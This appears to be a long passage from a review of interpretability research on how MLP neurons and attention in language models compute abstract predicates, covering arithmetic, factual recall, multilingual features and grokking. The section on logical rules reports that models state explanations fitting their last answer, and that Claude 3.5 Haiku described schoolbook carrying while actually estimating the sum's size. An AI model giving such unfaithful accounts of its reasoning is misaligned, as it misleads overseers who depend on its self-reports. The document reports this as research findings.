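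The only figure for the full set of 50 questions comes from scaling the most important neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23. Scaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as "Texas", in a majority of the questions. A demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, gets the same answer by suppressing the "capital" step. When the later step fails, the model falls back on the result of the earlier one, which is hard to explain unless it had worked out "Texas" on the way.

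The state-capital neuron's automatic description, 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', sounds like a surface pattern. But the prompts end with "Answer:", and their only "is" comes in "What is the capital", before the model has read the word "capital". The neuron therefore probably acts at the final colon, which means it covers at least two ways of asking for a capital. All 50 questions share a template, so a differently worded prompt, such as "Ohio lawmakers meet in", would better test how general the neuron is. A question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas would be a good control, because it resembles the original questions but doesn't ask for a capital.

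Some neurons in the circuit are clearly less abstract than others. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description 'words ending in "un"'. One neuron for the word "capital" responds only to English, while another responds to several languages.

### Features shared across languages

Translation is a strong test of how widely a feature applies because it changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features as multilingual, and 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the model shares many features across languages but doesn't use exactly the same ones each time.

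They then swapped three parts of the question separately:

| What they replaced | Replacement | Result in each language |
|---|---|---|
| the operation, "antonym" | "synonym" | a synonym of "small" |
| the word's meaning, "small" | "hot" | an antonym of "hot" |
| the language of the prompt | another language | the same answer in the new language |

The model gave suitable French and Chinese answers using "synonym" and "hot" features taken from English prompts. A unit that only promoted a list of English words couldn't have had that effect. However, the synonym features needed about six times their normal activation, with the switch occurring at about four times in each language, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model normally computes synonyms.

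To see how general such sharing is, the researchers recorded which features were active anywhere in paragraphs on many topics and in their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If the English and French texts each activate 1,000 features and share 500, the overlap is 500/1,500, or one third. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

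Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, English and French. The overlap with Chinese matters because English and Chinese share almost nothing on the surface, whereas some of the overlap between English and French could come from their shared alphabet and thousands of similar words. Still, the shared features for "say something large" often promote the English words more directly, and the other languages rely more on extra language-specific features.

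Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym task with single neurons, using six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages. They scored each neuron by the probability that it contributes more to the answer on a random prompt with some property than on a random prompt without it. A score of 1 means the neuron always contributes more on prompts with the property, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always contributes less.

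One neuron in layer 16 scored 1.000 for "hot" and contributed essentially nothing on the other prompts. It responded to "hot" in nine languages written in several scripts, and it distinguished "hot" from "cold" even though both concern temperature. A neuron in layer 14 scored 1.000 for the broader concept of temperature, grouping "hot" with "cold" and separating both from size and speed. Neurons for single words appeared in early and middle layers, while those for attributes like temperature appeared only in middle layers.

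Perfect scores can come from surface patterns too. One neuron in the first layer separated English prompts from all others with a score of 1.000, and its description is about the word "Answer". Presumably only the English prompts contained that word. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a neuron that ranked the 54 prompts at random would put the six English ones on top about once in 25.8 million tries. But because all 54 prompts come from one template, many different conditions agree on every example, as "Texas" and "rodeo" do in the small training set. The researchers' scores also estimate a neuron's contribution from slopes, not by intervening on the neuron.

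Agreement between subject and verb gives similar evidence: one neuron in that circuit responds to plural nouns in both English and Russian.

### Predicates on numbers

Arithmetic is a good way to test whether a model has learned a rule or memorised answers, because the rule is known. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced simple arithmetic in several open language models to a sparse set of neurons that each apply a simple heuristic. Each neuron is active when the problem fits a numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and it raises the scores of answers that match. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

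The features that Lindsey and colleagues found for 36 + 59 show how two conditions can determine an answer. One group estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. If "near 92" means from 88 to 97, then 95 is the only number that meets both conditions.

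Storing answers for pairs of last digits takes far less space than storing the answer to every sum. Ignoring order, there are 5,050 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 55 pairs of last digits. If the model treats a number like "36" as one token, each pair of digits covers many sums that have no number tokens in common.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6, earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the next number is the minute at which the period ends, 45. Another is academic references to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of that volume is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends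 in 8.

Arora and colleagues found matching neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and credit Nikankin and colleagues with finding them first. Using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they searched for neurons whose contribution depends on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neuron for answers ending in 7 scored 0.997.

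A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that fit well by luck, so the same search was repeated for remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Apart from a neuron for odd sums and one that depends on divisibility by 5, the search found little beyond last digits. Those exceptions make sense, because the last digit also determines whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and may track the rough size of the sum instead.

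The automatic descriptions of these neurons seldom mention arithmetic. One of the neurons for answers ending in 7 is described as responding to years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents. One for answers with a 6 in the tens place has a description about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president from 1963 to 1969. A better label for the first might be "the next number ends in 7", which covers both sums and dates. A researcher who tested it as "the sum ends in 7" would count its activations on dates as false positives, though the neuron may have the same function in both cases.

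"This number ends in 9" is barely abstract, since among the numbers below 100 it amounts to a list of ten. "The sum ends in 5" is more abstract because it combines conditions on two numbers and holds for both 36 + 59 and 12 + 83. It also generalises to numbers of any size, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added.

The estimate of size and the last digit together determine the answer only if the estimate places the sum within a window of ten numbers. For two-digit numbers that means one window out of about 20, but for six-digit numbers it means one out of about 200,000. So this combination can get every two-digit sum right without being a general method of addition, even though one of its parts is fully general.

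### Do networks trained on algebra learn its concepts?

Sums of small numbers have further structure that a network could pick up. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, trained small MLPs and transformers from scratch to predict group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, subject to a few axioms. A simple example is the numbers 0 to 99 under addition where the count starts again at 0 after 99. They asked whether the networks had learned three notions that never appear as labels in the training data:

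- Commutativity: a + b equals b + a.
- The identity element: adding 0 changes nothing.
- Subgroups: the even numbers, for instance, form a group of their own, because adding two of them always gives another.

To test commutativity, the researchers measured how often a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a, right or wrong. They compared this with its agreement on other pairs with equal sums, such as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. During training, agreement fell less and recovered faster for reversed pairs than for the other pairs. The internal vectors for reversed pairs were also more alike.

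But when Kvinge and colleagues left one number out of training entirely, the networks became less likely to give the same answer to both orders of a pair containing that number, and this agreement never recovered. It stayed above 1%, the rate for independent random guesses among 100 answers, but any network that favours a few answers would also exceed that rate. The researchers conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but that it isn't robust. Transformers also get part of it from their design, since a number starts with the same vector in either place, apart from information about position.

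For subgroups, probes were trained to tell whether both inputs belong to the subgroup, with random sets of equal size as a control. The probes usually did much better on real subgroups, especially in later layers. So the networks represent more than which two inputs they received, or the probes would have done as well on the random sets. But results varied a lot between runs, and probes scored close to chance on some networks that had learned the operation well. Accuracy on sums within a subgroup also rose no earlier than overall accuracy.

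The networks showed no sign of having learned the identity element. They learned sums with 0 at the same pace as all the others, and none could reliably tell that g + 0 = g for a number g missing from training. The second test is hard because the MLPs' code for 37 as an input is arbitrary, and only training examples link it to the output for 37. Without them, a network that had learned the rule "adding 0 returns the other number" would still have no way to pick the right output. The paper leaves open whether the networks lack the concept or the tests failed to detect it.

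Their explanation for the difference is that some notions help a network more than others. In a group of 100 members, commutativity applies to all 10,000 pairs, while the identity element determines the product of only 199. These small networks do only algebra, so the result is only a hint about language models. But it fits the arithmetic neurons, which also track the conditions that help with the most sums.

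### Is there a unit for "or"?

A more abstract kind of predicate would be a general logical operator, such as an "or" that accepts any two conditions given in the task. The hand-built gates compute particular cases, such as "in Dallas or in Houston".

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student project, looked for such operators in Llama models. Each prompt listed objects with labels that followed a hidden rule, such as "blue or a circle", and the model then labelled a new object and stated the rule. If one internal state represented the rule, changing it should change both the label and the stated rule. The project copied activity from a run with flipped labels into a normal run, at many layers and positions. Some of these changes flipped the label, but none also changed the stated rule. When the project instead swapped the label the model had just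 given, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time.

So the model seems to state a rule that fits its last answer rather than the rule that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 and did not mention estimating the size of the sum.

We can learn little about "or" itself from this. The project tried each rule once, on a small model that couldn't reliably label objects and state rules at the same time. Its experiment on operators was meant to test whether the model computes "yellow or a circle, but not both" in one step or from simpler parts, but it has no results. We still don't know whether a trained MLP block contains anything like a general "or".

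### Relations and the dispute over knowledge neurons

There is a little more evidence about relations. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected neurons in Llama 2 models that are especially active for one relation, whatever the entities, and switched them off. The models then got facts with that relation wrong, and made more errors as more neurons were switched off. Some of the neurons worked across languages. However, relations often shared neurons, even when they had little to do with each other, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved recall for another. By the look-alike test, many of these neurons are therefore too broad for their labels.

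Even a clean neuron of this kind would represent only a one-place predicate, such as "the text is asking for a capital". Arora and colleagues found one such neuron for state capitals but none for antonyms across their nine languages. Apparently a model can have a single dominant neuron for one relation and spread another relation over many neurons.

The best-known claim about facts in neurons comes from Dai and colleagues (2022), who located "knowledge neurons" in BERT whose values affect how likely the model is to complete a particular fact correctly. Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, objected that such neurons track patterns of expression. They used the same kind of method to find neurons for the grammatical agreement between words like "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They also showed that editing a fact in the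 network often fails to carry over to the reversed statement or to a synonym.

Grammar and facts look alike under this method, which counts against calling the neurons "knowledge". It is a weaker argument against calling them abstract, because grammatical conditions can be abstract too. "The subject is plural" can apply to thousands of nouns, so a neuron for it would be a better example of a higher-level predicate than one that stores "Dublin".

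The failure to reverse a fact follows from how neurons work. If a neuron's input weights match "the capital of Ireland" and its output vector raises the score of "Dublin", the neuron does nothing for "Dublin is the capital of", because its input weights don't match that text and its output doesn't raise "Ireland". The reversed fact needs a second neuron, which doesn't change when the first is edited. The failure therefore shows that the neuron stores a one-way association, but it doesn't rule out a predicate. A predicate like "in Texas" could fail the same test, because it also affects only the outputs that training has linked to it.

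The failure with synonyms is more damaging, because an abstract predicate should still apply when the wording changes. Later work partly answers this. In the antonym experiments, edited meanings carried over across three languages, which is a harder change than a synonym. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons for related concepts, which is evidence against neurons that each hold one fact. Neither result involves the edits that Niu and colleagues criticised.

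Their objection also suggests a stricter version of the Texas experiment. A feature that only helps the model write "Austin" after "capital" would pass the published swap test. If the feature instead represents the state, the same swap from Texas to California should also change the model's answers about the largest city, the governor and the neighbouring states, however the questions are worded.

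## Is the predicate computed in the MLP block or in attention?

A unit that passed that stricter test would show that later layers use a "which state" predicate, but not that the unit's own MLP block computed it. An earlier MLP block or the attention block just before may have written the predicate into the residual stream.

### Computed in the block or carried in

Researchers can freeze an MLP block, ablating all of it by holding its output at zero or another fixed value. Neither freezing the block nor probing before and after it can distinguish a block that computes a predicate from one that only amplifies a weak signal from attention.

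Researchers can also swap activity between prompts, as in the Texas experiment, but with one block's whole output instead of chosen features. If copying that output from the Oakland prompt changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the block's output carries the state. Swapped values come from a real run, so they usually distort the network less than zeros do. But if attention had already written the state into the block's input, that alone would make the block's output differ between the prompts.

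Comparing input with output is more direct. In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this for single neurons, using a measure it calls the non-linear excess. For two conditions A and B, it averages a quantity over each of the four kinds of case:

excess = E(A and B) − E(only A) − E(only B) + E(neither)

Any weighted sum of A and B has an excess of 0, which is the same identity that stops a linear readout from computing a conjunction exactly. A positive excess is therefore a sign of an "and". The useful step is to take the excess twice, once for the sum that enters the neuron's nonlinearity and once for the value that comes out:

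| Case | Neuron 1: sum in | Neuron 1: value out | Neuron 2: sum in | Neuron 2: value out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| excess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is the hand-built gate ReLU(A + B − 1), and its nonlinearity creates all of the excess. Neuron 2 reads a direction that already represents the conjunction. The two neurons have identical values in all four cases, so their activations alone can't distinguish them. The measure doesn't show where the conjunction that neuron 2 reads was computed, though. It could have been in an earlier MLP block or in attention.

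### Facts about a subject

Most of the evidence that the MLP computes the predicate comes from research on how models recall facts. The standard account is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J, with 6 billion, using unfinished facts such as "Beats Music is owned by" as prompts.

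They first examined the stream at the last token of the subject ("Music"). They converted it into word scores with the matrix that normally scores the next token, and took the 50 highest-scoring words. They then measured the share of these words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share approached 50% in the upper layers. It averaged only 19.3% for the subject's token vectors before any layer had processed them, even for the best token.

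To find out which blocks add these words, Geva and colleagues set block outputs at that token to zero for ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early MLP blocks cut the share by about 88%, measured at layer 40 of 48, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten blocks is crude, but the attention version is a reasonable control for the damage that any such intervention does. A more serious reservation is that a word like "Marvel" scoring high at "Iron Man" may be a stored association, and need not mean that the stream represents a condition like "is a comics character".

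The model then has to select the attribute the prompt asks for, and attention did more of this than the MLP blocks. Geva and colleagues checked, at the last token of the prompt, whether the top word in each block's contribution matched the model's final answer. At least one attention block matched for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one MLP block for 31.3%. Just before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words at the subject, so attention was not simply copying the subject's strongest attribute. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, an attention head's weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so attention may store some of the knowledge.

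### Athletes

Google DeepMind's study gives the clearest case of a lookup inside MLP blocks. The team studied how a pretrained model gets from an athlete's two-token name to their sport. Attention in the first two layers moves the first name to the position of the surname. Five consecutive MLP blocks can then identify the sport without any attention. Given the sum of the vectors for the two names, they distinguish American football, baseball and basketball with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

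This lookup needs a nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron applied a threshold to a weighted sum of the first and last names, and activated for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The sums for these two names add up to the same total as the sums for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so at least one of the invented names would also pass the threshold.

Among neurons that directly affect the sport, the median neuron's own nonlinearity created only about 23% of its non-linear excess. Earlier MLP blocks had already computed most of the "and". This counted against the team's first guess, that each important neuron detects a few full names in one step. Cutting the connections between the five blocks also made the model worse, which wouldn't happen if they all worked in parallel on the raw names.

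One neuron in layer 5 tends to activate more for baseball players than for other athletes. Its input and output weights point in similar directions (cosine 0.46), so it partly amplifies information already in the residual stream. When the team removed the directions through which it could receive known baseball information, its score for telling baseball players from others (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. So it probably also does some lookup, although baseball information could still reach it along directions the team didn't remove.

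The team thinks it mostly failed to work out the algorithm. Better tools wouldn't remove another limit of this case, which is that nothing in a name determines the sport. "Plays baseball" can therefore only be a list on the input side, even though it looks like an abstract predicate on the output side, where later layers can read one direction for every baseball player. This makes athletes a good test of where lookup happens but a poor test of whether the block has learned a general condition.

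### From a country to its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something closer to a general operation. They decoded the residual stream at the last token into words after every layer of GPT-2 Medium while the model answered a question about the capital of Poland. The top word was "Poland" for several layers, then became "Warsaw" after the MLP block of layer 19.

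They saved the vector that this block had added and inserted it in unrelated text. When the model was about to repeat "China" in a nonsense sequence ("table mug free China table mug free"), the same vector raised "Beijing". A fixed vector can do this if countries and their capitals lie at roughly the same offset from each other:

Warsaw ≈ Poland + o, Beijing ≈ China + o

The block then only needs to write o, which amounts to "give the capital of whatever is here". This is closer to the relation "is the capital of" than any unit tied to one country is. But the right capital became the top word for only 21.3% of countries, and typically rose from about tenth place to third. Even this required putting o in place of the last six MLP blocks. The method worked less well in GPT-J.

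Merullo and colleagues then tested when models need their late MLP blocks. They gave models lists of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. In one version, the example answer began with a capital letter, so the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown", a word that wasn't in the prompt. In the other, it could copy "brown" from the prompt. Removing 24 MLP blocks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, reduced accuracy by 73%, to 1%, on the first version and by 17% on the second. Removing MLP blocks also did less harm when models were asked for a capital city that the prompt had already stated. So the late MLP blocks matter most when the answer has to come from what the model learned in training, and attention can largely handle copying.

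### What changed after 2023

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer results also support the idea that MLP blocks matter for recall, but they weaken the claim that a given fact is stored in a particular block.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they let the state at the name pass through only a few chosen layers, and gave the skipped layers the activity from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. They searched for the smallest sets of layers that worked and found that a fact usually takes several layers, which need not be adjacent. In a separate test, they found that on average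 they could hold the state at the name constant after layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen without losing the answer.

Hochman and colleagues also found a second, deeper set of layers that worked for about 80% of the facts. Such backup routes can hide a block's role in a freezing experiment. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear whether the model normally uses the deeper route. Their swaps also replaced whole layers, so the results don't show how attention and the MLP divide the work within a layer.

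Other recent work does separate MLP blocks from attention. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that removing MLP blocks affects factual answers more than removing attention does, and that the difference between factual and function words is also clearer for MLP blocks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces recall to early and middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Those models fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, so the pattern is not limited to next-word prediction.

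*Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied vision-language models in the LLaVA family, which attach an image encoder to a language model. When the entity was given in text, the underlying language models used early MLP blocks at the tokens that name it. When the entity came from an image, only the middle and late layers at the end of the prompt were important. The lookup in early MLP blocks therefore seems to depend on input in the form those blocks learned to recognise, as one would expect of a key-value memory.

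### Thresholds that sharpen with depth

A 2025 experiment concerns the yes-or-no nature of predicates. Researchers gave GPT-2 Large pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They then moved the activations at that word, early in the network, in small steps from one version to the other. For many pairs the output hardly changed at first, then switched quickly, then hardly changed again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus.

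The researchers next froze all the attention outputs at their average over the steps, and the plateaus remained. Freezing the MLP outputs instead removed the plateaus. They also found that the switch gets sharper with every layer. Each MLP block responds a little more strongly to changes near the boundary, and the effects multiply. Ten blocks that each made the response there 1.3 times as steep would together make it about 14 times as steep.

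This fits the idea that MLP blocks turn a graded signal into something like a decision. I would not read much more into it, because the result partly follows from the setup. Only the activity at the last word varied, so freezing the MLP outputs removed most of the network's nonlinearity. The experiment also doesn't identify any condition that changes from false to true at the boundary. The boundary may only separate the continuations of two words.

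### What attention can compute

The usual division of labour is that attention gathers and the MLP block decides. But attention has a nonlinear part of its own. The score between two positions i and j, before normalisation, is

score(i, j) = x_jᵀ · M · x_i

where M is a learned matrix. Suppose the vectors simply mark which of ten grammatical categories each word belongs to. M is then a table of 10 × 10 numbers, and the score is the entry for that pair. An attention head can therefore look up a property of two words together before any MLP block has received both.

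Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, asked whether training finds this solution. Their task was to output a fixed random number for each pair of neighbouring categories. A one-layer model did much better when they pushed it towards gathering the pair with attention and decoding it afterwards than when they pushed it towards the table in attention. A model that they pushed towards neither did best, and it combined the two. The sequences were random and the attention lacked its usual normalisation, so this is weak evidence about how common the mixture is in language models.

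In factual recall, either attention or an MLP can also select the attribute that matches the relation in the prompt. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction for each case. In one, attention only averages the subject and the relation, and an MLP selects the attribute. The other has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation, where each head attends to the subject only if its own relation is the one in the prompt.

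Some evidence suggests that attention also takes part in abstraction itself. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained small transformers on sequences that repeat a hidden template with different digits. For the template AABBCCAC, a sequence might begin with 33117737 and 66227767. On templates absent from training, models with three layers and most models with two layers predicted the last digit of the fourth example almost perfectly, while models with one layer failed.

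In the successful models, one head attended from each digit to the place in the first example that corresponds to the next digit. Al-Saeedi and Härmä call it an abstraction head. That name may be too strong, because every example has eight digits and a head could find the right place by counting. The digit there is also a 3, while the answer is a 6, so some component still has to compute that both fill the role of A. That might happen in another head or in the MLP blocks, which these models also contain. The study displayed attention weights but didn't remove any component to test this.

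### The last MLP block of GPT-2 Small

If attention delivers finished information, a late MLP block may have little left to compute. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small and found that it mostly adjusts signals already in the residual stream. When Balogh added up the neurons' contributions on 160 factual prompts, the right answer was among the block's top ten words for only 18, mainly where the wording left little choice, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". "Paris" ranked 6,092nd after a prompt about France.

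Seven neurons in the block each respond to a different sign that the text is predictable. The block raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none of them was active, and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were. Switching off the neurons that a standard method identifies as storing the facts made the right answers more likely, which adds to the doubts about these "knowledge neurons".

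Balogh concludes that knowledge reaches this block through attention. That seems right, but it leaves open where the knowledge was computed. If early MLP blocks at "France" wrote "Paris" into the stream, and attention carried it to the end of the prompt, the last block would still receive it from attention. Balogh similarly uses depth to reconcile the finding with that of Geva and colleagues. Middle layers receive a half-formed prediction and can promote the right word, while the last layer receives a nearly complete one. No other layer of GPT-2 Small had a comparable structure.

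### Probing each component

A good probe score on a component's output is weak evidence that the component computed the property. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B phrases like "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict properties such as "is edible" separately from the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output of each layer. The classifiers could predict such properties from the attention output too, although the only earlier word was "An". Attention heads also attend to the current token, so they can copy a property that is already there.

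The order in which predicates become easiest to read across layers is more informative. Properties of single items peaked in layers 2–7, relations between two items in layers 8–12, and analogies between four items in layers 10–15. In one unusually demanding relation test, the classifier had to tell whether an animal would eat a food, and Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. A classifier that had only learned which foods animals eat would fail, because the right answers flip between the two groups. Performance on this test also peaked around layer 10. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, relations and analogies had two separate peaks with a dip between them, so a steady progression from simple to abstract doesn't describe larger models well.

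Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, probed for relations such as "child of" just before the model writes the second of two names. With five relations to choose from, chance is 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B they report:

| What the probe could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| full attention state | 86.8% |
| full MLP state | 85.9% |
| each head's contribution, kept separate | 91.1% |
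| the same contributions after passing through the MLP | 90.0% |
| only what each head brought from the first name | 64.6% |

The MLP doesn't make the relation easier to read, as one would expect if the relation arrives through attention. The last row shows that much of the relation comes from words other than the first name. But an attention head can only move information already in the residual stream at the token it reads from, and MLP blocks at that token may have written it there.

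In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) studied where models store narrow and broad concepts by swapping internal states instead of using probes. They copied the state for "bagel" into "The color of a cherry is" and measured how much more likely "brown" became. Averaged over many nouns, narrow concepts such as "soda" took effect in earlier layers than the broader concepts that include them, typically in 61–78% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some models and categories showed no such order, and the results for single attention heads were inconsistent.

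This resembles the Dallas ladder, with specific conditions first and general ones later, but the experiment doesn't establish where the network computes "is a food". The swap moves everything the model has computed about a noun, and the score depends on a property such as colour, so the result only locates the layers where a noun's state affects the answer. The study also never swapped an MLP block's output on its own.

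### Who does what

For one-place predicates of a word or name, the evidence favours the MLP blocks. Once attention has combined the parts of an athlete's name, five MLP blocks can map the name to a sport without further attention. In older models, early MLP blocks also supply most of the attributes at a subject. The evidence is weaker for conditions that depend on the wider text, such as "a state capital is wanted". None of these studies measured the non-linear excess for such a condition, so an MLP neuron that responds to it could be like either neuron in the table.

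MLP blocks and attention compute relations together. On the Dallas prompt, MLP blocks at "Dallas" probably write "in Texas" along with other attributes before any component selects the state. Attention probably carries forward information from the words specifying a state, and a head then uses it to pick the matching attribute. On this account, the relation consists of one-place predicates stored for the city and a query that selects among them.

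The same predicate can therefore come from different parts of the model in different sentences. For Dallas, "in Texas" has to come from memory. For an invented town that the prompt has placed in Texas, no early MLP block can have stored the answer, so attention has to fetch it from the earlier sentence. An MLP unit for "in Texas" that responds to such a town may only be passing on what attention supplied.

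## How much data, and of what kind, does it take for an abstract predicate to form?

The studies of Dallas, athletes and capitals all examined networks that had finished training. Training only adjusts weights to reduce prediction errors on the training text, and memorising enough cases would also reduce those errors. A general predicate therefore needs some advantage over memorisation during training.

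### What a shared unit gains

Each training example on which a neuron is active changes that neuron's weights a little. If thirty examples need the same output, their changes add up in a neuron that serves all thirty, while a neuron that serves one example gets only one change. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of how many examples the weight serves.

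Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and one unit raises the score of the right answer by a on k of the N training examples. If the scores are otherwise equal, the chance of a wrong answer on those examples is 1/(1 + e^a). The unit's strength a stops changing when the push from the remaining errors equals the pull of weight decay:

(k/N) · 1/(1 + e^a) = λ · a

λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, a unit that serves one example settles at a strength of about 1.6, which leaves a 16% chance of a wrong answer. A unit that serves thirty examples settles at about 4.2, which leaves a 1.4% chance. The squared strengths of thirty separate units add up to about 80, against 18 for one shared unit, so the separate units incur a larger weight-decay penalty and still make more errors.

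This calculation compares units that already exist, and leaves out how long a shared unit takes to form. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved that problem exactly for simple networks without nonlinearities. They treat the training data as a table of items and properties and split it into independent distinctions, such as "plant or animal". Each distinction has a strength s, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The network's version of it grows from a small starting value a₀ as

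a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2st/τ))

where τ depends on the learning rate. It reaches half its final value at time (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.01, that takes 0.75τ for a distinction of strength 4 and 2.3τ for one of strength 1. The network learns the distinctions that cover the most data first.

*Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, by Jones and McClelland, reports similar behaviour in a small transformer trained on 92 sentences, such as "robin can fly", about eight animals and plants. The network separated plants from animals first, then trees from flowers, and individual trees last. Every plant in the data except the pine has leaves, and for a while the network became more likely to complete "pine has" with "leaves". That prediction faded once the network began to separate the pine from the oak. The training data did not include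 "pine has leaves", so a network that only memorised sentences would not have made this mistake.

So 92 sentences can be enough to learn something like "is a plant", but these sentences contained little besides the hierarchy of living things. The MLP block played no part, because attention and the residual stream were sufficient for the task. The result is evidence about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, rather than about where a predicate forms.

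### Memorising first, generalising later

In other experiments, networks learned general solutions long after memorising their training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table of a mathematical operation and tested them on the rest. One operation was division modulo 97, in which the numbers from 0 to 96 wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn about it only from the equations it appeared in.

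The network was trained on half of the 9,312 equations and answered nearly all of that half correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy there. Power and colleagues call this delayed improvement grokking.

Another of their tables combines every pair of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, giving 14,400 entries. When the training share was around 25–30%, the networks still generalised with less data but took longer. Removing one more percentage point raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply that time by five to eight. Fitting the training set still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

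For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks didn't generalise within the allotted training time at any training share up to 95%. For operations they did learn, accuracy on training and test equations rose more nearly together when the training share was well above the minimum needed to generalise. The long delay between the two is typical of shares near that minimum.

Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, as the advantage of shared units would suggest. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones that don't, such as x − y. For operations like x + y, one rule covers two entries of the operation's table, though transformers may also learn such operations more easily because they can ignore the order of their inputs.

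Some evidence suggests that the networks that generalised had found higher-level conditions. In a network trained on the reorderings, the output vectors clustered into sets of reorderings that belong together algebraically, although the training data didn't label these sets. However, this evidence comes from a visual inspection of the weights, without a test of whether the network used the clusters.

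Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. As that size increases, training error falls and then stays flat (an L shape), while test error falls and then rises (a U shape), with its minimum at moderate weights. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set while its test error is still high, and its weights then have to shrink before it generalizes. Weight decay causes such shrinkage, but it can't be the only cause, since Power and colleagues turned it off for the million-step run. Liu and colleagues could produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and remove it from algorithmic tasks, so a network can learn a general rule without the delay.

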